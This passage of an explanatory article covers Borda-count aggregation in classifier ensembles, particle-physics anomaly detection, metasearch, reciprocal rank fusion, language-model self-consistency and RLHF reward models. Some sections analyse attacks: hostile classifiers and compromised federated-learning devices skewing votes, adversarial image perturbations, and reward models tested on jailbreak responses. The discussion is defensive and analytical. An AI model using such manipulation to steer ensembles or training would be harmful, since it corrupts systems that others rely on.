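Kuncheva and colleagues also warn that a neural network's scores may not make sense as probabilities if it has had too much or too little training. A trained combiner can partly correct for this because it learns from past examples what the scores indicate, whereas averaging uses the scores as they are.

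On the tweets, the best single classifier was right 78.0% of the time, more often than any untrained combination. But identifying that classifier requires labelled data, and with the same data one could have trained a combiner that was right 79.8% of the time.

### Recent work, including a search for unknown particles

More recent studies often use the Borda count as one of several components or baselines. *Ranking-based Fusion Algorithms for Extreme Multi-label Text Classification (XMTC)* (2025), which deals with very large sets of labels, uses it to put different systems' results on a common scale. With N results, it divides Borda points by N − 1, so first place is worth 1 and last place 0. Other rules can then combine these values, for example by keeping each result's lowest value.

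Alves, Almeida and Pimentel (2026), in *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches*, tested the Borda count on a problem where labelled data is impossible to get. Physicists want to find signs of unknown particles among simulated collisions like those at the Large Hadron Collider, without assuming what the particles look like. The candidates are collisions instead of labels. Each program, or detector, ranks the collisions from most ordinary to most unusual, and the Borda count averages each collision's ranks.

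The researchers simulated seven kinds of signal, with one signal collision for every 200 ordinary ones. They combined six clustering programs, which divide the collisions into two groups, and 15 outlier detectors, which learn what ordinary collisions look like. They then ranked each method against the others on each signal. A method's final score combines its average rank with how much its rank varied, and lower scores are better.

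| Programs combined | Borda | SUMMA | Median score | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clustering only | .793 | .762 | .788 | .868 |
| Outlier detectors only | .547 | .572 | .585 | .593 |
| Both | .605 | .573 | .574 | above .72 |

The Borda count beat averaging in all three settings, the opposite of what happened with essays and tweets. This is probably because the programs' scores measure different things. Some are distances, some are probabilities and some measure how badly a program reconstructs a collision from compressed data. Rescaling these scores to the same range doesn't make them measure the same thing.

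The Borda count did worst when it combined only clustering programs, placing fourth. Two of those six programs output only the group a collision belongs to, so they can't order the collisions within a group. As with decision trees, their rankings contain less information than they appear to.

SUMMA, its closest competitor, is a weighted Borda count that learns its weights without labelled data. It assumes that, for collisions of the same type, the programs' errors are independent. Two programs' rankings then agree only to the extent that both can distinguish signals from ordinary collisions, and the covariance of their ranks is proportional to the product of their skills. If the covariances are 6 between programs 1 and 2, 3 between 1 and 3, and 2 between 2 and 3, the skills must be in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1, so SUMMA uses 3, 2 and 1 as the weights.

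For most signals, the best individual program beat every combination, but the best program changed with the signal. LOF was usually among the best outlier detectors, yet it did much worse than most on a heavy particle that decays into top quarks. There it rated a random signal collision as more unusual than a random ordinary one about 80% of the time, compared with about 90% for most of the others. Alves and colleagues therefore recommend combinations for their consistency. Their scoring method rewards consistency directly, so it would suit a search for an unknown signal better than a search for a known one.

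### Duplicate labels

Classifiers don't vote tactically, but some of the Borda count's weaknesses in elections don't depend on tactics. For example, near-duplicate labels act like clone candidates. Suppose five classifiers decide whether a photograph shows a bed or a sofa. Three give "bed" a score of .60 and "sofa" .40, and the other two give "sofa" .90 and "bed" .10. The designer then adds the label "couch", and each classifier splits its old "sofa" score between "sofa" and "couch", giving "sofa" slightly more.

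| Rule | Bed and sofa | Bed, sofa and couch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality | Bed wins, 3 to 2 | Bed wins, 3 to 2 to 0 |
| Averaging | Sofa wins, .60 to .40 | Bed wins, with .40 against about .30 each |
| Borda | Bed wins, 3 to 2 | Sofa wins, with 7 against 6 for bed and 2 for couch |

The duplicate label "couch" hurts "sofa" under averaging because the two labels share support. It helps "sofa" under the Borda count because "couch" comes between "sofa" and "bed" on two of the rankings. Plurality gives the same result here, but it would also split the vote if some classifiers put "couch" first.

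This is easier to fix than in politics because the designer controls the list of labels. Merging "sofa" and "couch" and adding their scores restores the original results under all three rules. Similar labels that the system has to tell apart, such as breeds of dog, are harder to handle. One option is to choose the broad group first and then hold a separate count within it.

### Copied and broken classifiers

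No untrained combination beat the best single classifier on the tweets, perhaps partly because the classifiers made some of the same mistakes. Seven of the 16 used strings of two to eight characters, so their evidence overlapped heavily.

SUMMA can make the problem worse because it treats agreement as a sign of skill. Suppose three programs are equally good and each pair has a covariance of 4, so SUMMA gives them equal weights. If the first two also share errors that raise their covariance to 16, SUMMA gives each of them four times the weight of the third, although neither has improved.

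Face recognition provides a real example of overlap. In 2003 Lemieux and Parizeau, in *Flexible multi-classifier architecture for face recognition systems*, combined four programs that had to identify 1,196 people from one earlier photograph each. The best combination used only three of the programs. It raised the recognition rate by almost 6% over the individual programs and did slightly better than all four together. Two of the programs seemed to extract similar information from a face, and combinations that included both did relatively badly. Lemieux and Parizeau used only a form of the Borda count, so their results support combining different kinds of program but don't show that the Borda count is the best way to do it.

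Lemieux and Parizeau also changed the count to protect it against a program that fails on a particular photograph. If two programs rank the right person first and second but a third ranks them 550th, their average rank is 184. Treating every rank below tenth as tenth reduces the average to 4.3. This limit also helps the person in the earlier example whom one program ranks first and another 33rd. Their ranks now add up to 11 instead of 34, which ties them with a person ranked fifth and sixth.

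The limit discards the difference between 11th place and 1,000th, which matters little if positions that far down the list are mostly noise.

### Hostile classifiers

An attacker who controls one classifier can make it rank the right label last, just as a tactical voter ranks a strong rival last. If it also ranks a chosen wrong label first, that label gains m − 1 points on the right one, where m is the number of labels. How many uncompromised classifiers this cancels out depends on where they rank the wrong label.

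If the honest classifiers all put the right label first and the wrong one at random below it, the right label leads by m/2 points on average, so one hostile classifier cancels out about two honest ones. If they all put the wrong label second, the right label leads by only one point on each ranking, and one hostile classifier cancels out m − 1 honest ones, which is nine with ten labels and 999 with 1,000. Under plurality, it cancels out only one in either case.

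The Borda count is therefore most vulnerable when there are many labels and the attacker wants a plausible mistake, such as confusing one dog breed with another. Capping ranks at tenth place reduces the largest possible lead to nine points. Using each label's median rank protects better, because a minority of classifiers can't move the median outside the range of the honest rankings. But medians often tie, and they ignore much of the information that makes a Borda count useful.

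Averaging can be worse than both the Borda count and majority voting if scores have no upper limit, because a single enormous score can then decide the result. In federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without pooling their data, a compromised device can badly distort the average by sending an enormous update. As a defence, each device can instead rank the model's internal connections by importance and send the ranking to a server, which adds up the ranks. No device can then give a connection more than the points for first place.

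Using ranks limits the damage hostile devices can do but doesn't prevent it. Suppose honest devices place a useful connection, on average, half the length of the list above a useless one. A hostile device can place the useless one almost a full list length above the useful one, so it cancels out two honest devices. Hostile devices can reverse the order if they make up more than about a third of the total.

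### A Borda count inside a neural network

An attacker may also alter the input rather than the classifiers. Small changes to a photograph, often too slight for a person to notice, can make a neural network choose the wrong label. The effect of these changes tends to grow as the image passes through the network's layers. *REGroup* (Tiwari, Madan and colleagues, 2020) therefore lets several layers vote, so the decision doesn't depend on the final output alone.

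1. They record how strongly each of the last five layers responds to an image, with positive and negative responses kept separate. This produces ten voters.
2. For each of 1,000 labels, they average these responses over 50 training images that the network had classified correctly.
3. For a new image, each voter ranks all 1,000 labels by how closely its response matches their averages.
4. A Borda count of the ten rankings chooses the label.

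REGroup does not require retraining the network. The table compares REGroup with the original network and with other defences, on ordinary images and on images with fairly large changes meant to fool the network.

| System | Ordinary images | Altered images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original network | 76% | 0% |
| REGroup | 66% | 22% |
| Random changes to each input | 65% | 36% |
| Larger network trained on altered images | 63% | 45% |
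| The same, with extra layers to remove noise | 66% | 49% |

REGroup recovers some of the accuracy lost on altered images, but lowers accuracy on ordinary ones by ten points. The last two defences do better on altered images, but they start from a larger network and take a lot of computation to train. The right label was among REGroup's top five for 65% of the altered images, so the vote often ranked it near the top but not first.

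Tiwari and colleagues attribute part of this success to the Borda count's robustness to unreliable voters. Their main experiments don't isolate that effect, because they compare REGroup with other defences rather than with a plurality vote or an average of the same ten voters. Much of the benefit may come from using earlier layers, whatever the voting rule.

The attacks in these tests were also designed to fool the network's ordinary output. An attacker who knew about the vote could try to change the layers' rankings as well. Tiwari and colleagues list four earlier defences that had reported accuracies of 75% to 86% on altered images but fell to 0% when other researchers tested them more thoroughly.

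## How are Borda-style counts used in search and language models?

Search systems merge rankings of documents with the Borda count, or with similar rules that give more weight to the top of each list. The same rules can combine several answers from one language model. Developers also use the Borda count, without choosing to, when they train a language model on people's preferences, because under ideal conditions the standard method ranks outputs by their Borda scores.

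### Borda-fuse

A metasearch engine sends a query to several search engines and merges their results. The engines are the voters and the documents are the candidates, so there are few voters and many candidates. Aslam and Montague (2001) proposed a Borda count for this task, called Borda-fuse, in *Models for Metasearch*. If the engines together return c different documents, each engine's first document gets c points, its second gets c − 1, and so on. The documents that an engine omits split its remaining points equally, as in the averaging convention.

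They tested Borda-fuse on systems from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups run the same queries on the same documents. They merged random groups of up to 12 systems and compared the results with CombMNZ, a standard method that adds up a document's rescaled scores and multiplies the total by the number of systems that returned it. They also tried a weighted version, in which each system's weight was its average precision on other queries. Average precision measures how well a system puts relevant documents near the top.

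Weighted Borda-fuse beat the best system in the group on three of the four datasets and performed about as well as CombMNZ on all four, without using any scores. The unweighted version never beat the weighted one, and it did much worse on a set of web searches where some systems were far better than others. Montague and Aslam later switched to sorting documents by one-to-one majorities in *Condorcet Fusion for Improved Retrieval* and reported that this often outperformed existing methods.

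### Pages that some engines omit

A search engine may omit a page because it ranks the page too low or because it has never indexed it. Only a low ranking is evidence against the page, but whoever merges the lists usually can't tell which reason applies. Dwork, Kumar and colleagues (2001), in *Rank aggregation methods for the Web*, pointed out that any fixed score for unranked pages gives bad results in some cases.

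One experiment merged the top 100 results from seven search engines for each of 38 queries. On average, the lists for a query contained about 423 different pages, two-thirds of which were on only one list. If each list's leftover points were averaged over the pages it omitted, a page in last place on two lists would beat a page in first place on just one. Being listed at all would therefore count for more than position, as it does with classifiers that return short lists.

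Dwork and colleagues compared the Borda count with methods based on random walks. In one, a walker on page P picks a search engine that lists P, then picks a random page from that engine's list, and moves there if the engine ranks it higher than P. The pages where the walker spends the most time come first. This method is related to the Borda count, but it never uses an engine's list to judge a page the engine omitted. In another, the walker picks a random page and moves there if most of the engines that list both pages rank it higher than P. This method resembles Copeland's rule.

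The merged Borda ranking disagreed with the engines on 22.1% of the pairs they had ranked, the worst result of six methods. The Borda-like walk disagreed on 11.6% and the Copeland-like walk on 10.5%. The gap between the two Borda-style methods suggests that the treatment of omitted pages caused much of the merged ranking's disagreement. The test measured only agreement with the engines, not whether the pages were useful.

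They also wanted to keep out spam, which they defined as pages that a minority of engines rank too highly. Such a page loses its one-to-one comparisons with good pages, but a Borda count can still place it near the top. Their remedy, *local Kemenization*, works down a merged ranking and moves each page past the one above it for as long as a majority of the engines that list both rank it higher. This puts spam below the good pages and any Condorcet winner first. It also slightly reduces the Borda count's disagreements with the engines' lists, from 22.1% to 21.4%.

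### Reciprocal rank fusion

Many current systems use *hybrid search*, which runs a keyword search alongside a search by meaning. The two produce scores on different scales, so developers often combine ranks instead. The usual method is reciprocal rank fusion, which Gordon Cormack, Charles Clarke and Stefan Buettcher published in 2009. A document's score is

the sum, over all lists that contain it, of 1/(k + its rank),

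where k is a constant, usually 60. *Do Static Embeddings Add Value to Hybrid Dutch Retrieval?* (2026) attributes its popularity to its simplicity, its indifference to score scales and the fact that it needs no training. *The Fusion Tax* (2026), a study of when hybrid search hurts, cites documentation of the method by companies including Elastic, Pinecone and Qdrant.

The points fall faster near the top of a list. With k = 60, moving from second place to first adds 6.7 times as many points as moving from 100th to 99th, whereas in a Borda count both moves add the same number of points. Suppose two methods search a collection of 100 documents, and the Borda count rounds up, giving omitted documents 0 points.

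| Document | Ranks | Borda | Reciprocal, k = 60 | Reciprocal, k = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1st and 30th | 169 | .0275 | 1.033 |
| B | 15th and 15th | 170 | .0267 | .133 |
| C | 1st and omitted | 99 | .0164 | 1 |

B wins the Borda count, but A wins under reciprocal rank fusion. Setting k to 0 gives the Dowdall system, under which even C beats B. If every list is complete, reciprocal rank fusion approaches a Borda count as k grows.

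An item receives no points from a list that omits it. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025), which uses the method to search an AI agent's memories, counts this as an advantage because the item isn't penalised. However, the item still misses out on points that its rivals receive. With k = 60, an item that comes 61st on two lists beats one that comes first on one list and is missing from the other.

The best value of k depends on the task. *DAPFAM* (2025) tried 10, 30, 60 and 100 for patent searches and chose 30 for combining searches of short passages and 60 for searches of whole documents. Developers with labelled examples can also combine scores instead of ranks. *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026), a system for biomedical questions, tried both reciprocal rank fusion and a weighted sum of rescaled scores. The sum worked well on validation data with a weight of 0.6 on the keyword search. *When Should Queries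 Be Decomposed?* (2026) also tests adding raw scores, to keep the information that ranks discard.

### Ranked answers from one language model

A language model can give different answers to the same question if its output is partly random. A method from 2023 called *self-consistency* samples several responses, each with its own reasoning, and returns the most common final answer. Its users call this majority voting, but it is plurality voting, because the winning answer doesn't need more than half the votes.

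In *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2025) instead had the model end each response with a ranking of the possible answers, usually four or five. They combined eight rankings per question using a Borda count, instant-runoff voting or *mean reciprocal rank*, which uses the Dowdall system's points (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on).

They tested ten models on six tasks. Three were multiple-choice tests of common sense, school science and algebra. The other three were completing factual statements, reasoning about dates and unscrambling words. The table shows average accuracy across the six tasks and how many percentage points each ranked method added.

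| Models | Plurality | Borda | Instant-runoff | Mean reciprocal rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four small open models | 60.5% | +2.49 | +2.98 | +3.17 |
| Four medium open models | 70.7% | +1.82 | +2.19 | +2.22 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.4% | +4.85 | +4.94 | +5.33 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.9% | +0.16 | +0.48 | +0.37 |

The Borda count had the smallest average gain of the three methods on each of the ten models. The differences are small, but they fit the earlier finding that lower places in a ranking are often mostly noise, since the Borda count gives those places more influence than the other two methods do.

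It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the voting rule, because asking for a ranking also changes the prompt and may make the model consider more options. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the prompt with a medium-sized Llama model on two of the tasks. Taking the top answer from a single ranked response didn't consistently help, and it lowered accuracy on the factual statements, so the prompt alone doesn't seem to explain the gains. But on the factual task, the ranked methods beat ordinary self-consistency even when each response listed only one answer. With only one answer per response, all three ranked methods are the same as plurality, so that part of the gain must come from the prompt or from chance.

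The ten models in these tests are also old. GPT-4 Turbo, which dates from April 2024, was the most accurate and gained the least, so current models may gain little on questions like these.

### How training on preferences becomes a Borda count

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A separate program, the *reward model*, learns to predict these choices by giving each response a numerical reward. The developers then train the language model to produce responses with high rewards, while limiting how far it drifts from its original behaviour.

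Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

This formula doesn't account for disagreement between people. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied choices that depend on information the reward model doesn't have, such as who is choosing. They proved that the model then ranks responses by Borda score if every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared, there are unlimited comparisons, and the model can give each response any reward.

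The simplest case takes three steps.

1. If a response wins more comparisons than the model predicts, raising its reward improves the fit, and if it wins fewer, lowering its reward does. At the best fit, each response's predicted wins therefore equal its actual wins.
2. Every pair comes up equally often, so a response's actual wins are proportional to its Borda score.
3. If A has a higher reward than B, the model predicts that A usually beats B and that A beats every other response more often than B does. A therefore has more predicted wins than B, and by the first two steps it also has a higher Borda score.

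*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equality in the first step to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published it decades before the first language models.

### When most people's favourite loses

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three responses, A, B and C. Scaled to 100 people, 60 rank them ABC, 30 rank them BCA and 10 rank them CBA. A is the favourite of 60% and beats both rivals one to one, but B wins the Borda count with 130 points to A's 120 and C's 50. The best-fitting rewards are about 1.17 for B, 1.03 for A and 0 for C.

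| Comparison | People's choices | Reward model's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 60% | 46% |
| A over C | 60% | 74% |
| B over C | 90% | 76% |

All three predictions are wrong, but each response's predicted total number of wins is right. A, for example, has 60 + 60 = 120 actual wins and 46 + 74 = 120 predicted ones.

In their version of the example, A also has the highest average value to users, at 6 compared with 2.8 for B. Following the majority can also cause problems when some users have more at stake than others. They describe a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly high-income users would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Training on these users' choices removes the information, even though including it would greatly help a minority and only slightly inconvenience everyone else. The method does rank responses by average value when the differences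 between people are only random noise of the same kind for every response.

People who know how the training works can also manipulate it. If 11 of A's 60 supporters say they prefer C to B, B's score falls to 119 and A wins.

### The choice of comparisons matters

Halpern and colleagues prove a more general version of the theorem, in which some responses come up more often than others. A response's score is then its chance of beating a response drawn at those frequencies, counting a comparison with itself as a tie. In the example, B scores higher than A only if C makes up more than a quarter of the responses drawn. A developer who rarely generated C would therefore find that A scores higher, even with the same people judging.

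Near-duplicates can have this effect by accident. Language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer, and if they do this with C, B benefits. Halpern and colleagues warn that the number of paraphrases can change the rewards of other responses, as clones do in an election.

Developers commonly ask several people about each pair of responses and keep only the majority's choice. Training on those labels ranks responses by Copeland's rule instead of the Borda count, so A would win. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result that RLHF respects majorities if only one person judges each pair. With one judgment per pair, each vote a response receives is also a contest it wins, so the Borda count and Copeland's rule agree. But that person's choice may not match what most people would have chosen.

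### Helpful and harmless at the same time

The hidden factor can also be the standard that people apply. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which people chose the more helpful response in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. They relabelled half of it so that a reward model couldn't infer the standard from the prompt. They tested reward models on pairs of responses to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

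| Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with the cautious method | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious method learns a range of possible rewards for each response and scores it by the bottom of that range. A response that is helpful by one standard and harmful by the other has a wide range, so it gets a low score. This method roughly halved the preference for harmful responses but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points.

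### Real reward models can do worse than Borda

A real reward model can't set each response's reward separately, because it calculates rewards from features of the text. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) argue that the Borda result is therefore impractical as a description of RLHF. For models whose reward is a weighted sum of features, they proved that standard training can violate even the Pareto principle, which the Borda count satisfies.

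Suppose each response has two features. One group of people wants a high sum of the two, and the other wants a low first feature. Both groups prefer a response with features −0.1 and 0.2 to one with 0 and 0. But depending on the other responses in the data, the best-fitting reward model may reward a high first feature and ignore the second. It would then give a lower reward to the response that everyone prefers.

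Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, proved that the failure can still occur with more flexible models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks. They explain that frequent comparisons, or those between very different responses, can influence training more than one small difference on which everyone agrees. For weighted sums, they restored the Pareto principle in an idealised setting by making the comparisons equally large and spreading them evenly in all directions, though the model could still contradict majorities. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) changes the training algorithm instead, and reports fewer violations of both principles than standard training on real and artificial data.

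### Should developers choose another rule?

In a 2024 position paper, Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued that social choice theory should guide how developers handle diverse feedback. The debate resembles the older one about majorities. Halpern and colleagues report another criticism, that the Borda count favors bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* compares methods by how well they serve users on average. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit the method delivers. The paper assumes that each user assigns every response a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between responses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to those values multiplied by a number β. The higher β is, the more reliably users choose the response they value more.

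Without a limit on how far the language model can drift, RLHF is the same as a Borda count, and its distortion is at least about β for large β. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, trains the model to produce a mix of responses that no other mix beats on average, so in the example above it would always choose A. Its distortion is about β/2, which no method can improve on if each user makes only one comparison. With a limit on drift, Nash learning keeps the same guarantee, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β, or be arbitrarily large even for a fixed β if the two responses in a comparison aren't drawn independently. These are worst cases, so they don't measure how much users lose in practice.

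Developers could also keep reward models but train them differently. *Differential Voting* (2026) presents training objectives that correspond to other classical voting rules. Using these objectives would make the choice of rule explicit.
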